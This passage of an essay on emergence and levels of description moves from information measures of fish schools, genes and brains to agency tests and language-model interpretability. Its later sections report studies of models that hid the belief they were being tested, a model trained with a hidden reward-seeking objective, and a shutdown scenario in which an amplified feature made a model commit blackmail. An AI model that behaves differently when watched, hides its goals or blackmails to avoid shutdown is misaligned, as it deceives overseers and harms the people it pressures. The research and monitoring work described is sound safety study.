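| Boids, strong avoidance (almost random) | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
| Real fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The original test therefore missed schooling that is visible to the naked eye. The corrected test detects it but still finds no downward causation, because the score for that stayed negative, at −1.28 before the correction and −1.10 after. When Sas and colleagues applied every stage of the correction to the boids, the rigid flock went from the lowest score to the highest. The ranking of systems by how emergent they are can therefore depend on the estimator.

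The score can be positive even if the fish ignore each other. Suppose ten such fish each move with a correlation of 0.9 between their own movement now and a moment later. If the movements follow a normal distribution, the average of all ten provides about 1.20 bits of information about its own next value. Each fish provides only about 0.06 bits about that value, so Ψ is about 0.59. This may partly explain why the almost random boids scored above zero. One could check the result for real fish by calculating Ψ for ten fish filmed in ten different tanks.

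The correction may also be too large. Sas and colleagues estimated R as the smallest amount of information that any one fish provides, which is the most that all ten could share. They chose this estimate because it is easy to compute and behaves much like the alternatives in systems with normally distributed variables.

No version of Ψ can show what moves the fish. If somebody slowly moved a lamp over the tank and every fish followed the light, the current position of the school's centre would predict its next position very well without causing anything. Sas and colleagues accept that measures of information capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms. An experimenter could learn more by steering a robotic fish through the tank to see whether the others follow.

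### Conditioned genes and anaesthetised brains

Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, applied this kind of measure to computer models of genes that switch each other on and off. They trained 29 such models with Pavlovian conditioning. At first, one stimulus raised the activity of a chosen gene and another didn't. After the two had occurred together, the second could raise it alone. Causal emergence increased after this training. The journal published a correction to the paper in February 2026.

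If the increase is due to learning, the same stimuli delivered separately shouldn't produce it. But the models' equations are known exactly and a computer can run them in moments, so even if learning is the cause, "the network has learned to expect the first stimulus" may not be the best way to predict them. That description would be more useful for a living cell, whose equations nobody knows, if someone wanted to change its response with a sequence of drugs rather than by editing its genes.

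In their 2020 paper, Rosas and Mediano's team trained a program to estimate the position of a macaque's wrist from recordings made by electrodes on the surface of its brain as it reached for things. With the program's estimate as the macro-variable, Ψ was positive. It was lower when they trained the program on wrist positions shuffled in time, so the result didn't come only from the slow changes that all brain signals have. But they constructed this variable to match the wrist, so the result doesn't show whether the macaque's brain uses anything similar to move its arm. An experimenter could investigate that by stimulating the neurons.

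The double counting also causes practical problems with brain data. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown across mammalian brains* covers humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. An older measure of integration subtracts a simple sum over the parts from the information in the whole. Under anaesthesia, this measure stayed the same in humans and macaques and rose in mice and marmosets. In several datasets it was negative, which makes no sense for an amount of integration. The researchers' preferred measure adds the shared information back, and it falls when animals lose consciousness.

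Unlike with the fish, researchers have an outside check here, because they can see whether the animal responds. An anaesthetist who wants a warning that a patient is waking up needs only a reliable correlation between integration and wakefulness, but someone trying to wake a patient by changing the brain would need to know whether integration is what keeps people awake.

Researchers can also use a program to find the macro-variable. Yuan and colleagues describe a neural network that searches data, including brain recordings, for the coarse variables with the highest effective information. Researchers then don't have to guess which variable to use, but the one selected can still leave out information a doctor needs.

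### Agent or device?

Fish schools, gases and brains can all have good coarse variables, and most such variables aren't goals. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a test for goals in *Agents and Devices* (2018), which turns Dennett's stances into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and an *agent* by what it is trying to maximise. An observer then works out how well each kind of description predicts the system's behaviour:

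P(behaviour | device) = the sum over rules d of w(d) × P(behaviour | d)

P(behaviour | agent) = the sum over goals u of w(u) × P(behaviour | an agent pursuing u)

The weights w say how plausible each rule or goal was beforehand. If the observer starts with no preference between the two kinds of description, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

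Suppose a robot crosses a building with ten junctions, turning left or right at each. It could be heading for any of 16 rooms, all equally plausible, and each room has one shortest route. For the device description, we give a weight of 1/4 each to "always turn left" and "always turn right", and divide the remaining 1/2 equally among all 1,024 possible lists of turns.

If the robot makes a mixed series of turns that is the shortest route to the kitchen, those turns have a probability of 1/16 under the agent description and 1/2,048 under the device description. The probability that the robot is an agent is then about 99 percent. If it turns left ten times and this is the shortest route to the cellar, the probability that it is an agent is only about 20 percent, because a simple rule also predicts ten left turns.

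Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the weights the observer chooses, so two observers can disagree, as Dennett's critics would expect. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, and they demonstrated it on objects moving around a small grid. The definition uses only behaviour, so a chess program that looks up its moves in a table would get the same result as one that chooses the same moves by comparing their consequences.

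Zachary Kenton and colleagues addressed that problem with interventions in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so it fails the test. A robot passes if it discovers the change and starts switching the heater on when the room is hot instead. This test is harder to carry out than observation alone, because someone has to change the world and give the system a chance to respond.

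*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), gives a score in bits for a particular goal. It compares what the system does with a family of imaginary agents that favour better actions to different degrees. In situation s, such an agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of a), so β = 0 means choosing at random. If k actions are available, the score is

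the maximum over β of the average of [log₂ P_β(a | s) − log₂(1/k)]

The score is how much better we can predict the system by assuming it has the goal than by guessing at random. If there is cheese behind one of two holes, a mouse that always chooses that hole scores 1 bit, one that chooses it nine times in ten scores 0.53 bits, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

When nobody knows the goal, searching for the one with the highest score is a problem because any behaviour is perfect for some goal. A falling stone would get the highest possible score for the goal of following exactly the path it follows. To exclude such goals, the tester has to consider only goals about coarse outcomes, such as getting the cheese. The formula can measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, but somebody still has to choose the concepts used to state the goal.

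Tom Everitt and colleagues applied a related idea to language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They first measured each model's abilities on small tasks, then gave it a larger task that combined them. A fully goal-directed model would do as well on the larger task as its abilities allowed. Most of the models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short, and urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. Anyone who assumed that these models would do everything they could to reach the goal they were given would have overestimated their performance.

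### Access to every weight

Developers of a language model can read every *weight* (a number fixed in training) and every *activation* (a number the model calculates as it runs), which is more complete access than any brain scientist has to a brain. Together, these numbers are a complete low-level description of the computation. The description is not microphysical, because each number is stored in transistors made of vast numbers of atoms.

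This makes one kind of prediction trivial, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it on the same text and get the same output, apart from deliberate randomness and small rounding differences. Dennett's Martian predicts in the same way, and this method only covers the situations somebody thinks to run. A developer also wants to know what kinds of text would make the model lie, and there are far too many possible texts to try. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed predicting behaviour in novel situations as unsolved.

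For years, researchers mainly hoped to break the activations into features, as sparse autoencoders do, then work out how the features produce the output. The features left a lot out. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replaced the activations at one layer with a reconstruction from the best features of the time, the model became about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

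A feature can also seem relevant to a model's answer without affecting it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that responded to green things and promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "green" to "red", but suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature was connected to the codes that programmers use for colours, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green.

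They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group affected the answer, and they had a language model rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| What the ranking used | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature most | 0.457 |
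| The same, and the words it favours | 0.446 |
| The same texts, and the later features it is connected to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing. Goel and colleagues made the test hard by choosing features that look alike, and ten groups is a small sample. Even so, the result illustrates the difference between finding a correlate of behaviour and finding its cause. Here, researchers can test for causes by suppressing each feature and seeing how behaviour changes.

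In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn of a more basic error: several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They compare this to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. Meloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against definite alternatives. If an analysis suggests that a model represents "honesty", the same analysis should at least fail to find "honesty" in a random network.

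Other researchers are more optimistic about the low-level description. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that many people in the field misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so that a single neuron means little. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in one well-known image network made sense, but ordinary improvements to the design made 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes another result from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

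If this holds up, developers may not need a separate tool to find readable parts. But a readable neuron might still be like the first green feature. The original reason for this research, testingthewaters points out, was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations, including problems with models that nobody has built yet. A label that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may not fit its behaviour in those situations.

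### Translating activity into text

The largest teams have scaled back their attempts to explain models completely. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had aimed to understand its models fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Lindsey reports that a complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable.

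One way to do this is with a *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn a set of activations into text, and the second receives only that text and learns to reconstruct the activations. Both copies get a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate.

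The method condenses a huge list of numbers into a few sentences and checks how much of the information they preserve. The sentences are a coarse-graining and often describe what the model seems to be thinking about. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the sentences revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings with other methods.

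They had good reason to, because the training doesn't directly reward the first copy for writing something true. It rewards text from which the second copy can recover the numbers, so the two copies could come to use some phrases as a private code. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations became more informative during training in all three models they tested. A phrase could still be wrong in a way that hardly affects the reconstruction. For example, if it gets the topic right but says "wants to help" where "wants to seem helpful" would be accurate, the recovered numbers might be nearly the same.

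A method that takes less compute is to read single concepts from a model's middle layers with a fixed formula. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, made one such tool more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, mostly by discarding groups of activations that gave noisy results.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Developers increasingly need them because reading what a model writes now reveals less about what it will do. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

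### When the two descriptions compete

Dennett's contest between the Martian and the Earthling has a rough counterpart in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a model with the hidden goal of doing whatever it believed the systems that score its answers would reward, including things users wouldn't want. Four teams then tried to discover the goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

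This is evidence that inside access helps, but not necessarily that low-level description does. The three successful teams could search the training data as well as read activations, and the goal they looked for and found is a high-level description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later partly separated the two advantages. On a test in which AI systems investigate a deliberately misaligned model, systems with a natural language autoencoder did better than those without one, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

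Ascribing a belief to a model can also guide an intervention on its mechanism. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved well in them, but it sometimes remarked that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well only when it thought it was being tested, it might behave worse after release. The researchers compared its activations on texts about tests with those on other texts, and used the difference to suppress whatever represented being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Nanda uses the case to argue for simple methods, since this comparison was enough and the researchers didn't have to reverse-engineer the model. The researchers knew which difference to look for because they had a hypothesis about what the model believed.

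Goel and colleagues studied desperation in a similar way. In one test, an AI assistant learns that someone is going to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail that person. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses. Several features seemed to be about desperation, but most were connected to features for discussing it. Only one had connections that suggested acting on it, and strengthening that feature made the model commit blackmail. The label "desperation" was therefore too coarse to control the model, but a list of activations without any labels would not have been a useful starting point.

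An ascribed thought can predict a system's answer and still misdescribe how the system reached it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Assuming that the model knows arithmetic is enough for a user who wants only the sum, but predicting its mistakes requires knowing the mechanism, because an adder that estimates sizes will go wrong on different numbers from one that forgets to carry. Such tracing was still limited in 2025, and gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the texts the researchers tried.

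Predictions based on character have a similar weakness. Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a person is honest with friends, we expect some honesty at work. But describing a language model as honest may group together situations in which it behaves quite differently, much as "medium cholesterol" grouped patients with opposite risks. A developer can check this by testing the model in each kind of situation that matters and seeing whether the same internal features are active when it tells the truth in all of them.
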